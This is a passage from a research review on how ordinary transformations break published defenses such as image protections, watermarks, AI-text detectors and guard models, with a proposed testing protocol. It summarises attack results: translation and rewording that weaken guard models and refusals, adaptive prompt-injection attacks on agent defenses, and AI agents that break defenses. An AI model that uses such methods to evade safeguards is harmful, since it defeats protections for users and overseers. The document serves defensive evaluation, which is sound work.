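The tests used different criteria, so the next table applies a common rule. A defense counts as weakened if the transformation lowered its score at all, and as broken if it lost more than half of its original effect. For example, a detector whose detection rate falls from 80% to 39% is broken. For the eight portrait protections in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, the effect is 1 minus the structural similarity. For guard models, it is the F1 score. A dash means that the study results described earlier don't include a count.

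| Source | Defenses tested | Operation | Weakened | Broken | Attacker effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait study | 8 portrait protections | JPEG, then half size | 8 | 1 | Incidental |
| Grebe and colleagues | 5 versions of 2 image protections | JPEG | 5 | 2 | Incidental |
| Pleimling and colleagues | 6 image protections and hidden signals | Rebuilding with a ready-made model | 6 | 4 | Regeneration, best of eight instructions |
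| Kazempourradi and colleagues | 25 configurations of 12 image watermarks | JPEG | — | 1 | Incidental |
| Kazempourradi and colleagues | The same 25 | Crop to half of each side | — | At least 13 | Off-the-shelf |
| Liang and colleagues | 6 text watermarks | DIPPER paraphrase at 20 | 6 | 1 | Off-the-shelf |
| Liang and colleagues | The same 6 | DIPPER paraphrase at 40 | 6 | 4 | Off-the-shelf |
| Liang and colleagues | The same 6 | French and back | 6 | 3 | Off-the-shelf |
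| Shill and Nandi | 9 detectors of AI text | DIPPER paraphrase | 9 | 3 | Off-the-shelf |
| Shill and Nandi | The same 9 | Synonyms | 9 | 7 | Off-the-shelf |
| Dell'Anna and colleagues | 6 detectors of AI images, on StyleGAN2 faces | Sharing on Facebook | 6 | 2 | Incidental |
| Li and colleagues | 17 detectors of AI images | Repeated sharing | — | 5 | Incidental |
| Li and colleagues | The same 17 | Printing or display, then recapture | — | 8 | Off-the-shelf |
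| Abdullahi and colleagues | 8 guard models | Translating the conversation | 7 | 2 | Off-the-shelf |

Simple transformations nearly always weaken defenses, but how many they break depends heavily on the transformation. Replacing words with synonyms broke seven of the nine text detectors, while paraphrasing broke three. JPEG compression broke one watermark configuration, while a tight crop broke at least half of the same set. Even changing a setting in one program raised the number of broken text watermarks from one to four.

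The counts also depend on the threshold and the measure used to define a break. SynthID-Text only narrowly counts as broken by the stronger paraphrase. If a break required losing two thirds of the effect, the number of broken text watermarks in that row would fall from four to two, and synonyms would break three text detectors instead of seven. In the portrait row, only DF-RAP meets the rule, but Silencer-I would also count if the test were how well the lips match the sound.

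A more lenient criterion can reduce the number of breaks to zero. If a protection counted as unbroken whenever it kept some effect, as in *PREEMPT*, none of the perturbation schemes in that test would count as broken.

The "more than half" rule also doesn't account for how well a defense worked before the transformation. The log-likelihood detector of AI text counts as broken by paraphrasing, but it caught only 21% of AI texts before they were paraphrased. The rule doesn't depend on what the inventors claimed either, so some of these breaks don't contradict a published claim.

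Some evidence doesn't fit the table. The 2026 repeat of the MultiJail test by Lee and colleagues, for example, gives the difference in unsafe answers between language groups, which doesn't show what share of its refusals a model lost. An average also doesn't show how many defenses failed. Abud and colleagues processed more than 2.8 million images to test watermarks, and found an average detection rate of 59% across 24 schemes on the smallest images. Each scheme could work a little more than half the time, or about 14 could always work and 10 never.

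### Why no general failure rate follows

Dividing the table's total breaks by its total tests would give a meaningless percentage, because the rows count different things, including schemes, versions of schemes and configurations. Some defenses appear in several rows, and a study that tried five operations would count more than a study that tried one, so the percentage would mostly reflect which tests researchers happened to run.

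The tallies of adaptive attacks are more uniform, but they don't give a general rate either. Even if the 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues tested had been a random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of comparable defenses that survive would be 21%, by the same calculation as for the case reports (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). For the eight defenses that Zhan and colleagues tested, the limit would be 31%.

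Those limits apply only to random samples, and both groups of researchers picked their defenses by hand. Tramèr and colleagues picked for variety, which suits their aim of teaching others how to attack but gives a rare type of defense as much weight as a common one. Picking by hand also lets attackers choose designs whose weaknesses they can already guess, even if they report every result.

The ICLR 2018 sample avoids this problem because Athalye and colleagues tested every eligible paper, so the result for those nine papers has no sampling error. Applying it to other conferences or later years requires assuming that their defenses were similar.

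Publication bias affects these tallies as well as case reports. In *AutoAdvExBench*, which presents a benchmark where AI agents try to break published defenses, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers usually don't consider breaking one defense worth publishing. Attack papers therefore tend to present a type of failure that affects many defenses. A team that tried ten defenses and broke two would find it harder to publish than one that broke all ten.

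### How few defenses can be retested

*AutoAdvExBench* also shows how hard it would be to collect a better sample. Its developers started with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years. A simple program picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and the language model GPT-4o narrowed these to 1,652 that might propose a defense. The researchers then selected 211 that definitely described a defense, had public code and differed enough from one another. They got the code for 46 of these papers to work, from 40 separate repositories.

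The drop from 1,652 to 211 reflects irrelevant papers and near-duplicates as well as missing code. The drop from 211 to 46 is a clearer sign of trouble. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions, and the researchers gave up on a defense after a few hours. They stress that these failures don't make the papers wrong.

Most of the defenses, 165 of the 211, remain untested. Even if all 46 tested defenses were broken, the failure rate among the 211 could be anywhere from 22% to 100%. The untested defenses may also differ from the tested ones, because older defenses are more likely to rely on outdated libraries, and developers who document their code well may also test it better.

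Missing code used to be an even bigger obstacle. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 tally had no released code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all 13 defenses they studied, either publicly or on request. Recent defenses are therefore easier to retest, though their code may no longer run in five years.

In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best AI agent broke 11 of 51 working defense implementations, or about 21%. A break meant that accuracy on attacked images fell below half of the accuracy on clean ones. In the July 2025 conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a group of agents together broke 37% of the real-world implementations and 87% of a separate set that Google had rewritten for a self-study course.

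The gap between 37% and 87% shows that messy code stopped the agents more often than strong defenses did. In the March tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Some defenses may therefore have survived only because their code was hard to run. Some of the agents' successes are uncertain too, since the researchers may have used poor settings or simplified versions of the defenses. So the 37% measures what those agents could do rather than how many defenses are sound.

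AI agents now do more of the attacker's work, although Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each needs careful tuning to its target. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants read the code of three prompt-injection defenses and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents invented attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The *AutoAdvExBench* results came from models such as Claude Opus 4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so 37% is probably well below what agents could achieve now.

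Tests with simple transformations should be easier to automate than adaptive attacks. An agent wouldn't have to invent an attack, because it could compress a picture or translate a text with one standard command. The hard part is the software work of getting an old defense to run correctly.

### What a random sample would need

To estimate how often simple transformations break published defenses, researchers would need a complete list of the defenses in one family, such as image watermarks from a given period. They would draw a random sample from that list before anyone had tried to break the defenses. With a sample of about 100, the estimate would be within 10 percentage points of the true rate at 95% confidence. Equally precise estimates for all four families would require about 400 defenses in total, far more than any of the tallies above.

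The researchers would also have to choose the operations, their strengths and the definition of a break before testing. Otherwise they could raise the failure rate by trying more crops or stronger paraphrases until one broke the defense. If they tested several operations, they would have to report a failure rate for each, along with the share of defenses that at least one of them broke.

Defenses that wouldn't run would have to stay in the sample as unknowns. If 40 of 100 broke, 40 held and 20 couldn't be tested, leaving out the 20 would give a failure rate of 50%, but the true rate in the sample could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. At the reproduction rate in *AutoAdvExBench*, 78 of the 100 would be unknown, and researchers would learn very little even from a random draw. Drawing more defenses wouldn't help, because the unknown share would stay the same. The researchers would have to repair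 old code, rebuild defenses from their papers or ask the inventors for working copies.

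## Studies of evaluation practice and peer review

Saving a picture as a JPEG or translating a paragraph takes seconds, so developers could have run many of the tests that later broke their defenses, and reviewers could have asked for them. Few researchers have studied why they didn't. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of related fields, accepted papers with visible errors, and researchers' own accounts of peer review.

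### Impossible results in an accepted paper

Some evaluation errors are visible without running any test. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted a paper on Sabre, a program that filters adversarial noise out of an input before it reaches a classifier. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) pointed out that two of the published results were impossible.

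Sabre's developers reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to half the range from black to white. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same gray square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. On a dataset of spoken commands, they reported 84% accuracy without an attack and 96% under one of the attacks. But an attacker can always leave a recording unchanged, so accuracy under the best attack can't exceed accuracy without one.

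The developers replied that Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly, and that an attack might not find a damaging change even if one exists. The first reply may explain the figures, but it also means that the attacks were too weak to be informative, since leaving the inputs unchanged would have caused more errors. The second doesn't apply to a gray square, which an attacker can produce without searching. Carlini traced the results to a bug in the evaluation code, and correcting one line reduced accuracy under attack to 0%.

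A reviewer could have noticed both problems without the code. Carlini gave GPT-4 a screenshot of the paper and the 2019 checklist from "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness", and GPT-4 identified both. But he had asked it to name something concerning and told it where to look, so the test doesn't show that GPT-4 would have found the errors unprompted or approved a sound paper.

The checklist also recommends a simple transformation, adding random noise as strong as the attack. Sabre's developers hadn't tried this, saying they considered only attackers who calculate how each part of the input affects the classifier's answer. Carlini objects that anyone who can make those calculations can also ignore them. Developers who assume an expert attacker may therefore skip tests that a beginner would try.

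### What surveys of testing have found

Judging how common weak testing is requires looking at many papers. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. An attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with a model or its training data. The model then behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch on a picture.

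The survey covers backdoor defenses, which protect a model rather than a picture or a text. It shows how researchers in a related field choose their tests, but it doesn't measure how developers test watermarks or protective perturbations.

| Testing practice | Finding |
|---|---|
| Datasets used | Most often three, rarely more than six |
| Attacks tried | Usually one to five |
| Newest of the five most common attacks | From 2021, according to the survey |
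| Papers that considered an adaptive attacker | About 58% |
| Papers with public code | About 80% |
| Papers that reported how the defense affects running time | About 5% |

About 77 of the papers didn't consider an adaptive attacker. Papers at security conferences considered one more often (67%) than papers at AI conferences (55%). Abad and colleagues write that developers "almost never" test against such attackers, which doesn't fit their own count. The mismatch may arise because a paper can discuss an adaptive attacker without running a strong attack.

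The survey is also unclear about the datasets. Its introduction says that more than 73% of defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images, while its conclusion says that 73% were tested only on those. Testing only on those datasets would be a much more serious weakness.

Abad and colleagues then ran about 15 of the defenses under the same conditions. They used each defense's default settings, which they concede probably understated how well several of them can work. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs, only one defense blocked the backdoors while keeping the classifier accurate. On a collection of smaller pictures, one of the oldest and simplest attacks succeeded 94% of the time against another defense. The researchers conclude that a defense that passes hard tests may still fail easy ones. Similarly, the portrait protection DF-RAP barely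 changed under GridPure but failed after compression and shrinking.

No survey of this size seems to exist for watermarks, protective perturbations or guard models. The nearest equivalents are short reviews in benchmark papers, such as the WAVES list of six earlier robustness tests. Yao and colleagues describe two earlier tests of watermarks placed in only part of a picture. WAM's developers put watermarked rectangles of various sizes in the center of pictures and checked whether their program could find and read them, but they didn't alter the finished pictures. Another team applied 13 conventional transformations. Neither test included editing with generative models.

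*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) examined 72 papers involving language models, all from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half concern the security of the models themselves, and the rest use them for tasks such as finding software bugs. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. The count includes pitfalls that the reviewers judged only likely or partly present, so it doesn't mean that every paper's main result is wrong.

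Two of those pitfalls are especially relevant to tests of refusals, and each appeared in more than a fifth of the papers. One is prompt sensitivity, where a small change in wording alters the model's answer. The other is failing to identify the exact model version. Evertz and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks differed between versions, so a researcher who retests a defense under the same model name may be testing a different version.

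Weak scoring also affects studies of attacks. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that their scoring systems lacked criteria for individual requests, which led to misleading conclusions about how well the attacks worked. Giving evaluators written guidelines for each request reduced the variation between them by at least 76%. Vague scoring can therefore make a published break as unreliable as a published defense.

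### Possible causes

The strongest evidence is against testing defenses on static sets of attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested two defenses for AI agents, one that marks off the trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. The attacks in static sets had worked against some earlier model when researchers published them, so a new defense can block all of them and still be easy to attack.

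Developers may reuse the lists because automated attacks take so much computation. One standard attack sends a model 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to produce a single string of 20 tokens. But translation adds only one step per request and takes little computation, so that can't explain why a developer would leave it out, and developers may just be testing what the list contains.

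Evidence is mixed on whether developers test operations only one at a time. Combined operations defeated many copyright marks in the 1990s. But Bistroń and Piotrowski note that, among recent watermarks, Video Seal's developers report results for combined operations and TrustMark's developers use combinations by default. Testing single operations would also have exposed most of the weaknesses of the eight portrait protections, if resizing was among the operations tested.

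Unrealistic severity is easier to document. Glaze's developers tested only very heavy JPEG compression, but a test can also be much milder than it sounds. Bistroń and Piotrowski show this with Gaussian blur, whose two settings are its nominal strength and the size of the window of pixels that the program averages. With a window of 3 by 3 pixels, raising the strength from 1.0 to 2.5 lowered the picture's similarity to the original from 30.1 to 29.0 decibels, which is a rise of about 30% in the average squared error. With a window of 9 by 9, the same change lowered the similarity from 28.6 to 24.3 decibels, and the error nearly tripled. A developer who reports only the strength could therefore claim robustness to heavy blur after testing a light one. "JPEG quality 50" is also ambiguous, because the damage depends on the software and the picture.

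Averages can hide failures even when the tests are realistic. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and worst-case robustness of leading image classifiers across several types of attack. It also cites an earlier benchmark of 16 classifiers, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths. In the worst case, those classifiers did worse than random guessing, even where their average had improved. These results concern adversarial noise, but an average can also hide a watermark's weakness to cropping.

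Random variation can have a similar effect. When Abad and colleagues repeated one backdoor experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defenses. A developer who runs such a test once may publish an unusually good result without knowing it.

Missing code probably explains slow retesting better than lenient reviews. Most of the backdoor papers had public code, but *AutoAdvExBench* found that such code often fails to run. Working code helps reviewers only if they have time to use it, and Sabre's impossible results were visible in the paper itself.

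The evidence that conferences reward novelty over careful testing is mainly opinion and anecdote. Carlini believes reviewers are more tempted by a claim of near-perfect robustness than by a small improvement. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a researcher who found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned competitor. He documented this only on Twitter, saying the research community wouldn't value a paper about it. They also mention that a published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the original. This comparison is weak evidence because a critique might attract fewer citations for other reasons.

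Reviewers' workload is better documented. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, a tenfold rise in less than ten years. Reviewers are unpaid and have several weeks to examine the papers assigned to them. They don't have time to design an adaptive attack, but they do have time to ask whether a watermark survives cropping, so lack of time alone can't explain why they accept a paper with no such test.

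None of these studies compares accepted papers with rejected ones. They document weak testing, but they can't show which of these causes matters most, or whether developers who test more broadly find it harder to publish.

### Corrections after a break

A paper can remain in the record unchanged after someone breaks the defense it proposes. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the largest machine-learning conferences have no editorial board with the power to remove a flawed paper, and no standard way to attach a correction. The conferences can't force authors to withdraw an accepted paper, and authors rarely withdraw one voluntarily, even after acknowledging a mistake. ICLR allows public comments, but few readers see them.

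One example from Schaeffer and colleagues is a defense that won an Outstanding Paper award in 2022 at ICML, a leading conference. The paper claimed that training on a condensed version of a dataset protects privacy. Carlini and other researchers replied that statistical tests showed no improvement over a naive baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to publish such replies in a dedicated track. They acknowledge that part of their case rests on anecdotes, and they took part in some of the disputes they describe.

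Developers often accept that an attack on their defense works. Nearly all the developers whose defenses Tramèr and colleagues circumvented did, but telling the attackers so doesn't change the paper that later readers find.

Sabre's developers also accepted the first break, then added a rounding step to the program that the paper hadn't described and said it had always been part of the defense. Carlini broke that version and the next one. The developers then removed the rounding and said this fourth version matched the original experiments. Carlini broke it by reversing the sign of one setting in the attack. He points out that the original program can't have both included and lacked rounding, so readers can't tell which program produced the published figures. This is Carlini's account. He prints a reply from the developers, but it covers only his earlier criticisms.

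*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a more productive exchange, in which AI-Guardian, a defense that the same security conference accepted in 2023, improved after its developers worked with the people who had tested its weaknesses. An improved program, like the later version of Glaze, helps future users, but it doesn't by itself correct the claims in the original paper.

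### Are reviewers already too strict?

Eykholt and colleagues think reviewers have become too suspicious of defenses. In their account, reviewers have seen so many defenses broken that they now expect near-perfect protection, even against attacks nobody has invented yet. A reviewer who suspects a weakness can ask for more tests without naming an attack. The authors can't meet this request in the short time they have to respond, so the conference rejects the paper, and researchers lose interest in building defenses.

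Eykholt and colleagues give two examples from ICLR 2020. One reviewer dismissed a defense as "merely a clever version of gradient masking", meaning that the defense only made attacks harder to calculate. Another reviewer asked for an adaptive attack that the authors had already included. The authors asked how to make it stronger and got no answer. Eykholt and colleagues don't say whether either defense worked, so the examples show unhelpful reviews but not wrongly rejected defenses.

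They also counted papers on evasion attacks, which alter an input to fool a model, at two leading security conferences in 2023, and found 21 attack papers and only four defense papers. This fits their argument, but they counted only accepted papers. Equal acceptance rates could have produced the same imbalance if researchers had submitted five times as many attack papers as defense papers. Sabre and AI-Guardian also show that strict reviewing doesn't reliably keep out flawed defenses.

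Reviewers with no specific test in mind can be both too strict and too lenient, rejecting one paper on a vague suspicion and accepting another because its numbers look impressive. The incentives that Schaeffer and colleagues describe don't address this problem, because they don't help reviewers decide which tests to request. Conferences give their best reviewers free registration and can reject papers by people who review badly, though they rarely do.

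The complaint about unspecified attacks is much weaker for simple transformations. A reviewer who asks for a picture to be compressed at quality 75 has specified the test exactly, and the authors can run it within the response period. Eykholt and colleagues also cite evidence that such tests are realistic. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a deployed phishing-website detector and found a few pages that seemed designed to fool it. The pages' creators had used blurring, cropping and misspelling, and none had used an attack from the research literature.

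Eykholt and colleagues also argue that a model is only one part of a larger system, which can watch for suspicious behavior, such as the series of nearly identical inputs that many attacks send. In one of their experiments, a standard attack fooled a hardened classifier on all 100 test pictures. When a monitor looked for similar inputs, the attack succeeded on only seven pictures before the monitor caught it. Sending unrelated pictures for 35 rounds between attempts raised that number to 25.

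This kind of monitoring could help a company that runs a guard model or a detector on its own servers. But it wouldn't catch someone who translates a request once, because it relies on detecting a series of similar inputs. It also can't help an artist whose protected picture is already on someone else's computer.

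## How to stress-test a defense claim before publication

Developers could have caught many of the failures described above by running a series of tests, starting with the easiest. A defense that fails under JPEG compression needs a redesign, so experts would gain little by attacking it before then. After a redesign, the developer has to restart the series, because a change that fixes one weakness can create another. BlurGuard's blurring, for example, made VETO much more resistant to resizing but removed most of DeContext's protection.

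### State the claim first

In their 2019 guide to testing classifiers, Carlini and colleagues argue that every defense needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, the developer's claim is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. PhotoGuard's promise that people could share pictures as usual was hard to test because it didn't specify which image operations that sharing could involve.

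Before testing, the developer should write down the type of content, the operations and their settings, the false-positive rate, and how much of the defense's effect must remain for an item to count as protected. A developer who makes these choices after testing can pick the ones that make the defense look strongest.

The claim should also hold against an attacker who knows how the defense works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow a small secret, such as a key, if the developer can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A watermark key is only partly replaceable, because a new key doesn't protect content that already carries the old mark.

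Evaluators also have to keep what the defense can read constant during the test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails for language models, kept the attack, prompts, defense and scoring model the same and changed only the text in one internal slot. Depending on that text, the measured benefit was statistically significant in either three of four test conditions or none, a problem that a stronger attack wouldn't have revealed.

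A defense claim about refusals or guard models needs a written policy that defines which answers are violations. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight et al., 2025) argues that testing against clear product safety specifications should come before testing against abstract ethical principles.

### Run ordinary operations from mild to severe

The operations depend on the defense. The table gives a minimum list for each family, with an earlier result that justifies it.

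| Defense | Operations to include | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Image protections | JPEG compression, resizing, cropping, slight rotation | DF-RAP kept some of its effect under compression but lost most of the rest when the portrait shrank |
| Image watermarks and detectors | The same, plus screenshots and real uploads | A slight crop cut detection of VINE's watermark from 100% to 7% |
| Text watermarks and detectors | Synonyms, paraphrase, translation, invisible characters | Round-trip translation cut Binoculars' detection rate from 73% to 9% |
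| Refusals and guard models | Translation, rewording, added harmless text | GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of requests in Zulu and 1% in English |

Added text belongs on the list because many products look up documents and give them to the model with the user's request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guard models in this situation and found that even one harmless, irrelevant document made their judgments significantly worse.

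Each operation needs testing at several settings. Glaze's developers tested only very heavy compression. A broader test might use JPEG qualities of 95, 85, 75, 50 and 30. Developers should name the software as well as the numbers, because a blur that sounds heavy can be light if the program averages over a small window.

Carlini and colleagues recommend strengthening an attack until it always succeeds and plotting its success rate at each strength. For a watermark, that means compressing or cropping until the detector no longer finds the mark. If the detector still reports a mark in a picture reduced to plain gray, the test code or the detector is faulty. Results are also suspect if a stronger attack succeeds less often, as when one of the image detectors in Zhou and Wang's test seemed to improve under heavy compression.

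Developers also need to test sequences of operations, since many copyright marks of the 1990s survived single operations but not combinations. Testing every sequence is impractical, because five operations give 20 ordered pairs even before the developer varies the settings. It makes more sense to test a few that imitate real use, such as cropping a picture, posting it and taking a screenshot.

### Check usability and innocent inputs

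Next, the developer should check whether the altered content would still serve the person misusing it. If a tight crop removes a watermark from 40 of 100 pictures, but 25 of those 40 no longer show the subject, only the other 15 count as breaks. For image protections, the developer also needs to process unprotected pictures the same way for comparison, as VETO's developers did.

Testers should then run the same operations on innocent inputs, with the threshold unchanged, to see whether false alarms rise. The European Commission's code of practice on AI marking supports this step by calling for error rates on both a company's own marked content and other content, and for the same measures in robustness tests.

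*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) warns that a guard model may respond to a harmful request by writing content instead of classifying it. Evaluators should count that as a failure rather than drop the item.

### Report the worst operation for each item

Suppose a watermark survives compression in 90 of 100 pictures, resizing in 85 and cropping in 88. The average survival rate is about 88%, but an attacker can try all three operations on each picture and keep whichever removes the mark.

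Out of 100 pictures, compression removes the mark from 10, resizing from 15 and cropping from 12. If these losses overlap as much as possible, 15 pictures lose the mark and 85 keep it through all three transformations. If the losses don't overlap at all, 37 pictures lose the mark and 63 keep it. If the losses are statistically independent, about 67% keep it (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.88).

The three separate percentages can't show which case applies, so the developer needs results for each picture. For survival, the per-item calculation that Carlini and colleagues recommend is

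share surviving everything = mean over items x of [minimum over operations a of s(a(x))],

where s is 1 if the altered item keeps its protection and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging each operation first and then taking the lowest average gives 85%, which is only the upper limit.

According to Carlini and colleagues, the most damaging single attack often gives nearly the same result as the per-item calculation, which would put the example close to 85%. But their experience comes from attacks on classifiers. Compression weakens a watermark, while cropping can move it out of position, so the two attacks may defeat the watermark in different pictures.

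Adding operations to the list can lower the per-item figure but never raise it. With ten operations that each leave 98% of pictures protected, the share surviving all ten is between 80% and 98%. Two defenses are therefore comparable only if their developers used the same list and settings. Sequences of operations can also push the figure below the 63% in the example, because a picture may survive compression and cropping separately but fail when someone does both. Each sequence should count as another operation on the list.

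### How many items a claim needs

A developer who sees no failures still needs enough items to rule out a low failure rate. If 1% of items would fail, the chance of seeing no failures among 300 random items is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Three hundred items without a failure therefore support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. More generally, to show a rate below p, the number of items n must be at least

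n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p when p is small. A single failure raises the requirement considerably.

| Failure rate to rule out | Items needed with no failures | Items needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Here a failure means that at least one operation on the list defeated the protection. Kazempourradi and colleagues give a higher figure, 3,688 images for a rate below 0.1%, because they allow a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%.

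The table applies only to independent items from the population that the claim covers. Thirty pictures with ten crops each are not 300 independent items, and results on 300 celebrity portraits are weak evidence about drawings. Similarly, statistical guidance from the US standards agency NIST (AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes a language model's score on a fixed list of questions from its expected score on the wider population of questions.

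Random testing is also unlikely to find very rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly.

### Clean the inputs, then attack the whole defense

Before that search, developers of detectors and guard models should add any cleaning they can, such as stripping invisible characters. They then need to rerun the earlier tests, including those on innocent inputs, because cleaning can also alter untouched documents, as Shill and Nandi found. People who publish protected pictures can't use this step.

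The adaptive attack should target the complete defense, including any step that cleans the input. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) shows why a standard package of attacks isn't enough. The defense classifies noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines the results. It remained about 62% accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a widely used package. Zhang and colleagues replaced the combining step with a simple average, built adversarial pictures against that simplified version, and used them on the real defense. After further tuning, the attack reduced accuracy to 11%.

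Checking the original test would have exposed its weakness. Zhang and colleagues altered the classifier so that every picture had a successful adversarial version nearby, and the original attack code found it only 60% of the time. Developers can check simple tests the same way, by running them on an older defense known to fail. For example, a rotation test has a bug if it finds no problem with a watermark that rotation destroys.

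Attack code needs checking too. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's developers, found an error in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' retest that allowed changes ten times larger than the defense's stated limit. In the corrected version, one program saves the altered pictures and a separate program tests them against the original defense. This arrangement also suits compression tests, because the detector reads real JPEG files instead of simulated ones.

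A good adaptive attack can be simple. Tramèr and colleagues' successful attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original defense papers and needed only known techniques. They also described their reasoning step by step, because attack papers usually show only the final version that worked. A developer who reports failed attacks should also explain what they tried and why it might have failed.

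### Release enough for outsiders to retest

Carlini and colleagues ask developers to release the code, the trained model used in the paper, installation instructions and a one-line command that runs the whole defense. They report that the team that retested the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them. They also estimate that only one paper re-evaluates earlier defenses for every ten that propose new ones, so a defense that is hard to run may never be retested.

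For language models, Nasr and colleagues recommend simple defenses that people can easily query, because human attackers still often outperformed automated ones in 2025. A watermark developer who can't publish the working key can release the program with a test key. The altered files should also be public so others can check whether the content was still usable.

### What official guidance covers

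*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), outlines a process for evaluating safeguards against misuse of advanced AI models. Developers state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular retests, and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. UK AISI wants third parties to gather or assess some of the evidence. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy.

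UK AISI's outline lists no particular transformations, but the EU code lists many. The code also requires signatories to test their marking before release and regularly afterward, under conditions that represent real use. Companies that build on another company's model may rely on that company's tests, but they remain responsible for compliance.

Other official documents mainly cover measuring what models can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft published for comment in January 2026, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft calls for confidence intervals and for claims that don't overgeneralize. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard testing from its best-practice document, even automated tests of refusals. A developer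 therefore has to combine UK AISI's general process with a list of operations from elsewhere.

### Cost and the limits of a fixed list

Suppose a developer tests 300 pictures with five operations at four settings each, plus five sequences of operations. That makes 25 versions of each picture, or 7,500 in total. Adding an equal number of harmless pictures brings the total to 15,000. A detector that takes a tenth of a second per picture would finish in 25 minutes.

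Image protections take longer to test because every version needs an AI edit and a matching edit of the unprotected picture. At ten seconds each, 15,000 edits would take about 42 hours on one machine. Testing a tool like Glaze requires training new image generators, so its developers can try only a few settings and should start with those a copyist would choose. Much of the cost of testing refusals is paying people to check translations and judge answers.

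Developers soon start training their defenses on any fixed list of test transformations. Carlini and colleagues warn developers not to train directly on rotations, common distortions or random noise if they use them to test general robustness. But training on such transformations also makes defenses sturdier, as it did for the hardened version of VETO. Developers can therefore train on some transformations and reserve others for testing. For guard models, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* recommends new prompts that don't derive from public benchmarks.

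The list also goes out of date. Talluri notes that new attacks can reverse the rankings that a fixed set of attacks produces. The European Commission says the EU's AI Office will review the code of practice at least every two years, but image generators now change within months. Each published result should therefore name the versions tested and the date.

Passing the ordinary tests supports only the claim that a defense withstands ordinary handling. Whether it withstands attackers depends on how much effort they can put in. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of language-model evaluation, concludes that current alignment techniques may provide bounded rather than absolute robustness. A developer who claims resistance to attack should state how many attempts, how much computing power and what access the attacker had.

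### Word the claim narrowly

The broad claims in the next table are illustrations, not quotations. The narrow versions use results from earlier sections.

| Too broad | What the results support |
|---|---|
| The noise prevents AI editing. | With VETO's strongest hardened setting, edits succeeded 10% as often as on unprotected pictures after JPEG compression at quality 71, and 53% as often after GridPure. |
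| The detector resists paraphrasing. | On RAID, Binoculars caught 68% of AI texts after DIPPER reworded them, down from 74%. It also flagged 14% of human texts that DIPPER had reworded. |
| The watermark survives translation. | At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector found SynthID-Text in 23% of research-paper conclusions by Qwen2.5-14B after a round trip through French. |
| The guard works in African languages. | The largest gpt-oss-safeguard model's F1 score fell from 95 to 81 when the conversation was machine-translated and the policy stayed in English. |

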